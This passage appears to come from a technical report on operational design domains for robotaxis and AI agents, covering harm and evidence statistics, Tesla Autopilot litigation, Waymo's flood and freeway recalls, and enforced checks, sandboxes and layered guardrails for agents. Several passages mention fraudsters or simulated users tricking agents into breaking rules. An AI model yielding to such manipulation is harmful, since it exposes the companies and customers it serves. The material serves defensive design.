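Many of those four will be ordinary things in an unfamiliar combination. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares two scenes that both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed signpost, and the car should wait for the pedestrian to cross and then drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds a portable sign, and the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, and so does every street inside a geofence.

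Twenty ordinary features can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a domain that permits each feature separately normally permits all of these combinations. Some of Koopman's other examples depend on the calendar, such as Halloween, a road closure for a foot race, or the queue of cars outside a school on the first day of term. A limit on hours or dates could exclude some of these, but it would also reduce service on days when many people want a taxi.

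A geofence also concentrates a fleet's trips in one area, so the record for that area grows faster than it would if the fleet spread the same trips over ten areas. The engineers therefore get to know its odd junctions sooner, a benefit that a count of excluded events does not include.

For an AI agent, a limit on contacts works somewhat like a geofence. If the invoice-paying agent could read mail only from the 140 approved suppliers, it would no longer receive unusual requests from strangers, but it would still receive them from suppliers, including any that a criminal sent from a supplier's hijacked account.

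### A formula for harm

A short formula combines these quantities. It gives the harm H that a system can be expected to cause in unfamiliar situations over some period:

H = T × u × q × s

T is the exposure, meaning the number of trips or tasks in the period, and u is the unseen share. The probability that the system responds badly to a new kind of situation is q, and s is the average severity of the harm when it does. De Gelder and colleagues used an earlier model of similar form in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). They multiplied the expected values of exposure, severity and controllability, which is how well the people involved can still prevent the harm.

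Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day (T), 0.1% of trips meet a new kind of event (u), the system handles 2% of those events badly (q), and each one handled badly causes £5,000 of harm on average (s). The fleet then meets ten such events a day and causes an average of £1,000 of harm. The geofence cuts u to 0.046% and the harm to £460. If a lower top speed also halves s, the harm falls to £230. Better judgement would lower q, and halving it to 1% would bring the harm down to £115.

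Restriction lowers u and s, and judgement lowers q. The formula multiplies these quantities, so halving any one of them has the same effect on the harm, and a company can choose whichever is cheapest. Growth raises T. If the fleet in the long-tail example and its record both grow a hundredfold, T rises a hundredfold and u falls tenfold, so the harm rises tenfold. The company would then have to cut q × s to a tenth to keep the total harm the same.

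The invoice-paying agent's limits work mainly through s, because they cap each payment at £2,000 but leave u nearly as high as before.

The formula treats the four quantities as independent, but in practice they may not be. If the boundary excludes mostly easy novelties, such as odd road markings, and leaves the hard ones, such as people behaving strangely, then q rises as u falls, and the boundary achieves less than the formula predicts. Restricting a system also gives its engineers fewer chances to measure q. They can try to measure it with staged events on a test track or in simulation, but Koopman points out that both test only what somebody has already thought of.

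Severity is also hard to estimate, because the worst outcomes are usually missing from the record. Koopman compares them to the top prizes in a lottery. Someone who studied a million tickets would probably never see a $1 million prize and would conclude that none existed. The average severity engineers calculate from past incidents is likely to be too low for the same reason, unless something such as a low top speed or a payment cap limits the worst case.

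### How much evidence a domain needs

Before opening a domain, a company has to show that the rate of failures inside it is low enough. The simplest evidence is a record with no failures. If the true failure rate is F per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F), which is close to 3 ÷ F when F is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs at most once in a million miles, a company needs about three million miles without one. The 299 test cases in Wiesbrock's example come from the same calculation.

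*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. If deaths did occur, as Kalra and Paddock expected, the fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20%, and 11 billion to show reliably that the rate was 20% better than that of human drivers. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no worse.

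These figures made a strong impression in 2016, when Google had 55 test cars and had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since driven hundreds of millions of miles. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", since 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. The required mileage has not changed, however, and the fleet accumulates it by carrying passengers before the evidence is complete.

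Restricting a fleet to safer roads makes driving easier, but the fleet then needs more miles to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock based their calculation on the death rate for all American roads, and they note that a system with narrower abilities would need a different benchmark. On quiet city streets where human drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, the fleet would need 550 million miles instead of 275 million to show that it was no worse.

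The same method can set a target for a single function. Betschinske and colleagues work through ISO 21448's example of automatic emergency braking, in which the system must not brake unnecessarily more often than people cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year gives the average distance between collisions. If that average were a million miles, the rule of three would require three million miles without an unnecessary emergency stop. The researchers also review proposed methods for reducing this mileage, and find that each has gaps and none can fully replace road testing.

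All these calculations assume that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) limits such models to an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. Koopman objects in an email to a list for safety engineers (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025) that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Lorenzo Strigini, whose reply Jones quotes, agrees that the assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful because it gives the best case. A company that falls short even under these assumptions has claimed too much.

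The rule of three concerns failures and does not measure whether the record covers the variety of situations in the domain. To estimate that, some engineers use the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector must open to own every card in a set when some cards are rare. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied it to drone recordings of German motorways in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. A neural network sorted 9,841 three-second scenes into categories according to how the vehicles moved. The researchers then added an imaginary category with a chosen probability and simulated random draws until every category, including the imaginary one, had come up. The table gives the number of scenes needed to be 95% sure of having seen every category.

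| Probability of the imaginary category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Most of these numbers are close to the 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 that the rule of three gives, because the rarest category takes longest to collect. The exceptions are in the top row, where some real categories are rarer than 1 in 1,000 when the network sorts scenes more finely, so they take longer to collect than the imaginary one. With 9,841 scenes, the recordings are complete only by the easiest standard in the table, that of 64 categories and a probability of 1 in 1,000. Roßberg and colleagues had to use far fewer simulation runs than their formula required, and describe the results as approximate.

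The method assumes random draws and correct frequencies for the known categories. The frequencies are probably wrong here, because the researchers had balanced the data to contain about equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and scenes in which the car kept its lane. The method also adds only one missing category, while a long tail contains many. If 100 categories were missing, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a collector would need about 76,000 scenes to be 95% sure of seeing them all, compared with 30,000 for one. Even rarer categories could together make up a large share of scenes, and a company that stopped collecting at the calculated number would not know it had missed them.

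### When the domain changes

When a company adds a city, its cars meet a different mix of situations, but its existing estimates describe the old mix. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance of meeting something new on a trip in the first city, and the failure-free miles put an upper bound on the failure rate there. The second city also has situations that the first did not, which adds new coupons to the set in the coupon collector problem.

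As a rough calculation, suppose a fleet has driven a million trips in one city and has an unseen share of 0.1%, of which 0.06% depends on place and 0.04% does not. It then opens in a second city with the same kind of long tail and an exponent of 0.5. After 10,000 trips there, it has a hundredth as many trips as in the first city, so the part that depends on place is ten times larger, at 0.6%. Adding the 0.04% that carries over gives an unseen share of 0.64%, more than six times that of the first city. The company's overall average would hide this difference because nearly all its trips were in the first city.

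A system's old record is still useful after its operating context changes, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) try to determine how useful in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They think companies and assessors tend either to reuse all the old evidence or to discard it all. Like Wiesbrock, they treat a domain as a set of probabilities, since the same city contains the same scenarios in winter and summer but in different proportions.

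Their example is a car that has driven safely through a winter and now faces a summer. The assessor is initially 80% sure that the chance of failure per scenario is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, because only 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, compared with 14% in winter. The method covers every set of prior beliefs that fits these statements and gives the least favourable result.

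With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the failure rate in summer is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to about 89.9%, so they can stand in for about 120 summer scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor is uncertain whether summer is worse than winter.

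The ratio of roughly eight to one depends on these particular figures. More importantly, the example moves from a harder season to an easier one. Companies that widen a domain usually move to harder conditions, such as from dry streets to rain or from suburbs to a city centre. An assessor could hardly be 90% sure that the new conditions were no worse, and without that belief, the old record counts for much less in this argument. The company has the least evidence from the new domain, but would then need nearly all its evidence to come from there.

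One solution is to widen the domain in small steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. The assessor calculates a cautious lower limit on the chance that the fleet will operate without failure for a limited period ahead, and the company matches the scale of its deployment to that figure. Each safe period then supports a somewhat stronger claim about the next. This keeps the risk small while the evidence is thin, although the calculation still depends on how well the operating data represent the conditions that come next.

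## Keeping a system inside its domain and stopping at the edge

A domain limits novelty only while the system stays inside it, so someone has to state the domain's limits and something has to enforce them. The system or its operator also has to notice a domain exit, when conditions stop matching the domain because the system moved or the world around it changed. The system then needs a safe fallback.

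The sample robotaxi may drive in rain of up to 4 mm an hour. Its company could enforce this limit by refusing new trips when heavier rain is forecast, and could fit a rain sensor in case the forecast is wrong. If the sensor measures 6 mm an hour during a trip, the taxi might pull over or ask a remote assistant what to do. Any of these steps can fail while the others work, and the best-known failures happened at different steps.

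### Advisory and enforced restrictions

A restriction is advisory if a manual, contract or prompt states it but nothing technical enforces it. It is enforced if software, hardware or a physical barrier applies it regardless of what the system or its user chooses. The long dispute over Tesla's Autopilot is largely about which kind a carmaker has a duty to the public to use.

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Tesla's manual described the steering function, Autosteer, as intended for controlled-access highways, which have no crossing traffic, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in Florida when the car hit a lorry crossing the highway. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce its findings, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five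 other carmakers add safeguards to limit automated control to the conditions it was designed for.

Another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash in Florida in 2019. Tesla told the NTSB that domain limits do not apply to a level 2 system, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable. J3016 does give level 2 features a domain, but Tesla's argument is partly reasonable, since the driver can see the road and is responsible for the car throughout. However, the limit then depends on the driver paying attention, which drivers have less reason to do when the car steers itself.

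After a long investigation, NHTSA concluded that the controls on Tesla's Autosteer might not be enough to prevent misuse, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. Its software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still switch it on outside its intended roads, so the update did more to keep them attentive than to restrict where they used it. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall to resolve the investigation. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

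The plaintiffs in the Benavides case argued, among other things, that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads for which it was unsuitable. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. It argued that the driver had been speeding with a foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

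The verdict means that a company can't count on a line in the manual to protect it in court. It does not establish that a geofence would have saved Benavides Leon, because a driver without Autosteer might also have reached for the phone. For a driverless taxi, a manual is no help because nobody in the car is responsible for following it. California requires that such vehicles be incapable of driving themselves outside their domain, which means the restriction must be enforced.

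### Noticing a domain exit

Limits on place and time are easy to monitor with a map and a clock. Limits on rain, slippery surfaces or unannounced roadworks are harder to monitor, because the taxi has to detect the condition before it can check whether the domain allows it.

Engineers can also look for unfamiliar inputs without specifying conditions in advance. A trained network represents each image as a list of numbers. A typical detector measures how far the list for a new image lies from the lists for the training images, and raises an alarm when the distance is unusually large. It might catch the smoke that nobody at the robotaxi company thought to include among the conditions to monitor. However, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, point out that a detector of this kind does not determine whether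 the system is still inside its domain. A bus with a strange advertisement on its side may set off the alarm although the taxi can pass it safely, while black ice may look just like the wet roads in the training data. A company needs to monitor both specified conditions and unfamiliar inputs, and even then it will miss some exits from the domain.

Systems have traditionally needed a separately trained detector for each named condition they recognise. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (May 2026), Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, most of them connected with Volkswagen, tested whether vision-language models could replace these detectors. Such models take images and text together, so an engineer can add a condition by describing it in words. The researchers collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, such as road markings, weather and signs, including faded or hidden ones.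 They measured recall, the share of images for which the model named the right condition.

Recall depended heavily on how the instructions were written. When GPT-4o received the 232 conditions as a plain list, its recall was 0.40. Splitting the job among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, raised it to 0.59, and making each expert reason through set steps raised it to 0.73. Asking the model to identify the type of road first cut recall to 0.22, because an early mistake ruled out the right answer later. Of the four models tested with the best instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.73 and the weakest reached 0.45.

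Ünal and colleagues judge that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to serve as a car's only domain monitor, but they think such a model is useful for checking a route in advance, when people can correct its mistakes. The test images were also easier than real driving, since each showed its condition clearly and most were taken in daylight. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and much better ones have appeared since, so newer models may score higher.

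On a second set of street images with fewer and more common conditions, recall rose above 0.9 for every model, but false reports were a problem. About 18% of the objects GPT-4o reported were wrong, as were 29% of Gemini's. Ünal and colleagues warn that a false report can make a car stop or disengage for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

False alarms matter even more on the road, because domain exits are rare there. Suppose that a taxi is outside its domain in 1 minute of driving in 10,000. A detector catches 95% of these minutes and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving for about 17 hours, covers a million minutes in a day:

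| | Minutes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 100 | 95 |
| Inside the domain | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

Only 95 of about 1,095 alarms are real, or about 9%. If every alarm made a taxi stop, the fleet would make a thousand needless stops a day and still miss five minutes in which it should have stopped. Catching every exit would barely raise that share. For half the alarms to be real, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

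The same detector's alarms are much more reliable when exits are common. If a storm raises the frequency of exits to 1 minute in 100, then in 10,000 minutes the detector catches 95 of the 100 exits and raises about ten false alarms, so about nine alarms in ten are real. A company could therefore let taxis act on the detector alone during a weather warning and have a remote assistant check each alarm at other times. At a minute each, checking the thousand daily false alarms would take about 17 hours of staff time.

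### Fallback

What a system should do after a real alarm depends on who is available to help. A level 3 system can hand over to a person, but the handover takes time. At 60 mph a car covers about 27 metres a second, so it travels about 270 metres while a driver takes ten seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel. A system that detects a fog bank only 100 metres ahead has less than four seconds before reaching it. It therefore has to anticipate many exits from its domain.

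At level 4 the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable, stopped state in which a crash is less likely than if the trip continued. It might stop in a parking space, on the hard shoulder or, if it can't reach anywhere better, in its lane. It has to choose the safest of these, often in the same bad conditions that made it end the trip.

Remote assistance can sometimes keep the car from having to stop. In June 2026 Waymo's remedy for a recall over freeway construction zones included giving remote staff more scope to help, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Remote staff usually only advise the car, so a poor connection does not leave a moving car without a driver. But remote help does need a working connection and someone free to answer.

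### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which reproduces Waymo's account, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it into a creek. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that another Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

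The San Antonio car detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly, so better sensors alone would not have prevented the accident. Waymo said that on faster roads, cars with the defect tended to slow but not stop for water that might be impassable. It recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software.

On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. In the harm formula, this lowered the chance of meeting a flood without improving the response to one. It made sense as an emergency measure because Waymo could narrow the domain within hours, while new driving software needs development and testing.

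The interim limits had been in place for a month when they failed to keep a car off a flooded road. On 20 May more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the evening rush hour. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts as one of its inputs, but it said the flooding began before the service had sent one, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026). Waymo told CBT News that an empty car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Footage showed a car standing in water almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

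Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how its cars would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. A limit based on weather reports would not keep a car away from such a flood, so it would have to recognise the water and stop, which the San Antonio car had failed to do.

Waymo suspended service in several cities after the storm. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, supported the pause but added that a robotaxi service cannot avoid bad weather forever, because the rest of the world has to function in it (*Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Transport Topics).

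In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) recorded that Waymo was still developing the recall's final remedy and required the company to describe it in an amended report. By September, Waymo was carrying passengers in San Antonio again, using software that it said was better at detecting floodwater and adjusting the route. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) did not link this software to the recall, so it is unclear whether the software is the final remedy. Better detection alone would not be a full remedy, because the April car had already detected the water.

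### When stopping causes harm

A stopped car can still do harm. During the Atlanta storm, a Waymo with a passenger tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park that was no safer than the road. The passenger said that a customer service agent had to reverse it out manually. Waymo replied in AJC that its staff can suggest manoeuvres but cannot drive the cars remotely.

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals. Particle.news' *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Robotaxis During Flash Flood Warning, Resumes Service* reports that robotaxis stopped at dark junctions or in traffic lanes and added to the congestion, because the number of failed signals had overwhelmed the remote staff. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross.

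Asking for confirmation is a sensible fallback when one traffic signal fails, but it works badly when hundreds fail together. Suppose that 800 taxis each ask for help once an hour, and that 40 remote assistants each take a minute to answer a request. On an ordinary day, about 13 assistants are busy at any time. In a blackout, each taxi asks again after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can answer only 40 requests a minute, so each taxi gets an answer every 20 minutes on average. It spends five of those minutes driving and about 15 standing still, possibly in a junction.

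The company could hire more assistants, but most would have nothing to do on ordinary days. It could also let the taxis cross dark junctions without an assistant's confirmation once many signals have failed, but it would then be relying on the driving software in the situation for which it had added a human check. Or it could take the taxis off the road as soon as the power fails, before they start to block it.

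When heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November 2026, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car blocked one of the few passable lanes and made the traffic worse. A passenger elsewhere in the city spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times, and could not get through to support. Waymo then suspended service for the rest of the day. It said that new software and closer coordination with the city would reduce disruption in future. Stopping was clearly better for the car than what happened in San Antonio, but it delayed everyone behind it.

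Stopping is safest when few cars do it at once and each finds a place out of the way. If a whole fleet uses the same fallback, a storm or power cut that reaches all its cars together can make many of them stop at once, some of them in the way.

### Emergency geofences

California's 2026 rules let local emergency officials declare temporary no-go areas for autonomous vehicles. According to the DMV announcement reprinted in Sierra Daily News' *California Adopts Nations Most Comprehensive Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving an electronic notice. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars break the rule.

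A closure notice can close a street while a driverless taxi is driving along it, which puts the taxi outside its domain without any driving error. The taxi also can't use its normal fallback of parking, because a car parked inside the closed area is still in the fire brigade's way.

The rule depends on the official messaging the company and the company messaging the car. It should work well for a fire that closes two streets. In a blackout like San Francisco's, a car already waiting in a junction for a remote assistant may be unable to leave without help from the same overloaded staff. For such cases, the rules also require manufacturers to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and to fit a two-way voice link in each car (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*).

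### Enforced limits for AI agents

If a company writes "never pay a new bank account" into an agent's prompt, the restriction is only advisory. The agent will usually comply, but it may misread the instruction or lose track of it in a long task, and a fraudster may persuade it to make an exception. The company can instead enforce the limit in several ways.

The simplest way to keep an agent inside its domain is to leave out the tools for actions outside it. If an invoice-paying agent has no function for adding a supplier, nothing written in an email can make it add one. Software can also check the agent's actions against an allowlist, which is a list of what is permitted, such as certain suppliers, commands or web addresses. An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a separate computer or a walled-off part of one, with its own files and little or no network access, so that a mistake inside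 it cannot damage anything outside. If people configure it incorrectly, however, the agent may still reach real systems.

A rule-based check is a small program between the agent and a tool. When the agent tries to pay £2,400, the program compares the amount with a £2,000 limit and blocks the payment. It can instead hold the payment until a person approves it, although people who get many approval requests may stop reading them.

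Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how far checks like these can go in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (April 2026). They call such checks symbolic guardrails and contrast them with neural guardrails, in which another language model judges whether an action is acceptable. A second model can reduce the number of mistakes but cannot guarantee that a particular action will never happen.

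Hong and colleagues began with 80 published tests of agents' safety and security. In 61%, the designers had written no rules for the agent, and in another 24% they had given only a general aim, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining it. A program would have no specific rule to enforce in these tests. The five tests with general, checkable rules all concerned agents with a narrow job and few tools, whose rules a designer can list in advance.

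The researchers then went through the rules for three such agents, which handled airline bookings, controls in a car and medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%, and all but five of those 93 needed only simple checks. One airline rule bars the agent from cancelling a flight the customer has already taken. In the original test this rule was only in the prompt, although the booking system could easily have checked the date.

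In the last part of the study, the agents worked with and without the checks. The table shows how many tasks they completed in each condition, and how often an agent without the checks broke at least one rule that code could have enforced.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke a rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
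| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks in place, the agents broke none of these rules, because the program refuses any action that would break one. The completion rates are more informative, since engineers often fear that restrictions will make an agent less useful. The airline agent's gains could be due to chance, but the other two agents' gains are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that refusals help because they come with an explanation, which the agent can use to choose a permitted action.

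The choice of tools also affected how often the medical agent broke a rule. With two generic tools, one for reading data and one for writing it, it did so in 39% of runs. Eight specific tools cut that to 23% without any checks. When simulated users tried to trick the agent, it broke a rule in 78% of runs with the generic tools and 62% with the specific ones. Against these users, the checks worked far better than the specific tools.

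The study is limited because a language model wrote the rules for the medical agent and the newer of the two models tested dates from 2025. Better models break fewer rules, as the airline results show, so the gap between stating rules in a prompt and enforcing them in a program has probably narrowed since then. The gap matters most where a single failure would have severe consequences.

A check is also only as reliable as the information it uses. To enforce the rule that customers may cancel only their own tickets, the program compares the ticket's owner with a customer number that the agent supplies. The agent might mistakenly copy that number from the ticket, and the check would then pass whoever owned the ticket. Taking the number from the customer's login would prevent this, because the agent would no longer control it.

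Code could not enforce the other 26% of the rules. Some concerned tone, some forbade the agent to invent facts, and some required it to collect information in a set order. Others depended on common sense, such as a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. A program could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but then it would turn away someone who writes "I want my money back". Engineers can often make a vague rule enforceable by replacing it with a cruder one, but they have to decide whether the cruder rule still serves the original purpose.

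### More than one layer

Most of these checks run when the agent calls a tool. Bensalem and colleagues argued in May 2026 that checks of any single kind must leave gaps, because different facts become known at different times. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three residents' rooms and bring water if needed. Before it sets off, software can check whether the plan matches the request and the home's rules. Some facts emerge only on the way, such as that staff have closed one room for a medical procedure, or that a corridor is badly lit and the robot should slow down. The robot can control how hard its arm presses against a resident's hand only during the handover.

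They propose a separate layer of checks for each stage. The middle layer compares the surroundings with the operational design domain and decides how much freedom the robot has. If the chance that each layer does its job is known, there is a simple lower limit on the chance that all of them do:

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each layer is at 99%, the limit is 97%. Making one layer perfect would raise the limit only to 98%, so a company that keeps improving its prompt filter while neglecting the other layers will soon gain little.

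The paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own. Its claim that three layers are the minimum depends partly on how one counts, since a single program that ran checks at all three stages would count as three layers in one. The third layer would also have much less to do for an agent that only handles documents than for a robot with an arm. The more basic point about timing is sound and also applies to the invoice agent. The company can check the supplier list before the agent starts, but no one can see that an invoice duplicates last month's until it arrives.

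Estimating the probabilities is harder than combining them. Bensalem and colleagues concede that the steps of an agent's task depend on each other, so the usual statistical methods don't work, and that the estimates must be redone whenever the company changes the model.

### Stopping halfway through a task

For a car, the minimal risk condition is at least easy to picture. An agent's equivalent would be a state that can safely last until a person has time to look. Doing nothing does not always leave things in such a state, because the agent may already have changed something.

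Suppose a company moves its accounts to a new bank, and an agent has to cancel 140 regular supplier payments at the old bank and set them up at the new one. It cancels all 140, and then the new bank asks for a security check that is outside the agent's domain. If the agent stops there on a Friday evening and messages the finance officer, no supplier will be paid on Monday. If it had set up all the new payments first, stopping before it cancelled the old ones could make the company pay every supplier twice.

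A better plan is to move one supplier at a time, so that a stop at any point leaves at most one partly moved. Databases offer a stronger safeguard, the transaction, in which either all the steps take effect or none do. Two banks are unlikely to offer a shared transaction, so the company would need a way to undo each step. Some steps, such as sending an email or completing a payment, cannot be undone. The agent should leave those until last and check beforehand that nothing in the remaining steps is likely to stop it.

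Stopping can also be partial. In the scheme of Bensalem and colleagues, the middle layer can take away some of the agent's tools or shorten the time it may work before a person checks on it. The agent at the new bank could lose the power to cancel payments but keep the power to restore them, and use it to put the old arrangements back before Monday. The company has to decide this in advance and write it into the domain alongside the limits. Otherwise the agent will have to work out a safe way to stop in a situation nobody prepared it for.

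## What happened when driverless cars were allowed into more places

Waymo's first driverless taxi service in California covered less than one metropolitan area, and the state has enlarged the permitted domain three times since. In November 2025 the company began taking passengers on freeways. A year later, the state closed its freeways to Waymo's driverless cars.

### Waymo's permitted domain in California

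After the DMV approves a domain, the state's utilities commission must approve the company's passenger safety plan for that domain before the company can charge for driverless rides. The dates below come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which approved the latest enlargement.

| Domain or addition | Approved by the DMV | Approved for paid driverless rides |
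|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle model, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

The second approval came seven weeks after the first in 2024 and nine weeks after it in 2025, but the latest one took almost nine months. Waymo caused some of the delay by waiting ten weeks to file its plan. In May 2026 the commission's staff also asked for more detail on how the company keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions.

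San Diego's public transport operator protested against the latest expansion. It feared that stopped cars would block its buses and trolleys, as they had blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say in where driverless taxis operate. The commission's staff rejected the protest on procedural grounds. They left the cars' driving to the DMV, so the passenger safety review did not cover the concern about blocked buses and trolleys. They regarded local control as a policy question for another proceeding.

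The area Waymo serves can be much smaller than the area where it is permitted to operate. When the DMV approved the November 2025 expansion, Waymo gave no timetable for most of the new territory, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. It planned to start carrying riders in San Diego in mid-2026, but it could not charge for driverless rides in the new areas until the commission approved this in August.

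A map of the permitted domain is therefore a poor guide to how much experience the cars have in any part of it. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Waymo Operational Design Domain Map* marks the November 2025 addition with lighter shading, but the cars may not have carried a paying passenger on some of those streets until months after the approval. The delay between approval and service can be useful, because a company that opens its permitted area district by district can check its record in one before entering the next, as the confidence bootstrapping method recommends.

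Waymo also limited its service by type of road. By November 2026 it offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### Freeways and construction zones

A freeway has no pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights or oncoming traffic, and Waymo had driven autonomously on freeways for years before it carried passengers there. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that experts wonder why the roads that were supposed to be easiest seem to be the hardest. Part of the answer is probably that freeways are no longer simple during roadworks. A lane can become a work zone overnight, and a car approaching at 65 mph has only a few seconds to detect it.

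The problems began in Phoenix in April 2026, when one Waymo car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing the incidents on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and how the cars responded to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between closure cones into freeway lanes where people were working. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. In June the company recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles that could use freeways without a driver.

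In its amended recall report, filed with NHTSA on 2 July, Waymo gave two possible causes, which could also occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo did not name those hazards, but a hypothetical case shows how such an error could arise. A lorry drifts towards the taxi, and cones close off the lane on the taxi's other side, which looks empty. Software that gives far more weight to avoiding the lorry than to avoiding the cones will steer into the closed lane. A human driver might do the same for a moment, but would know there may be workers further along and would slow down or leave the lane.

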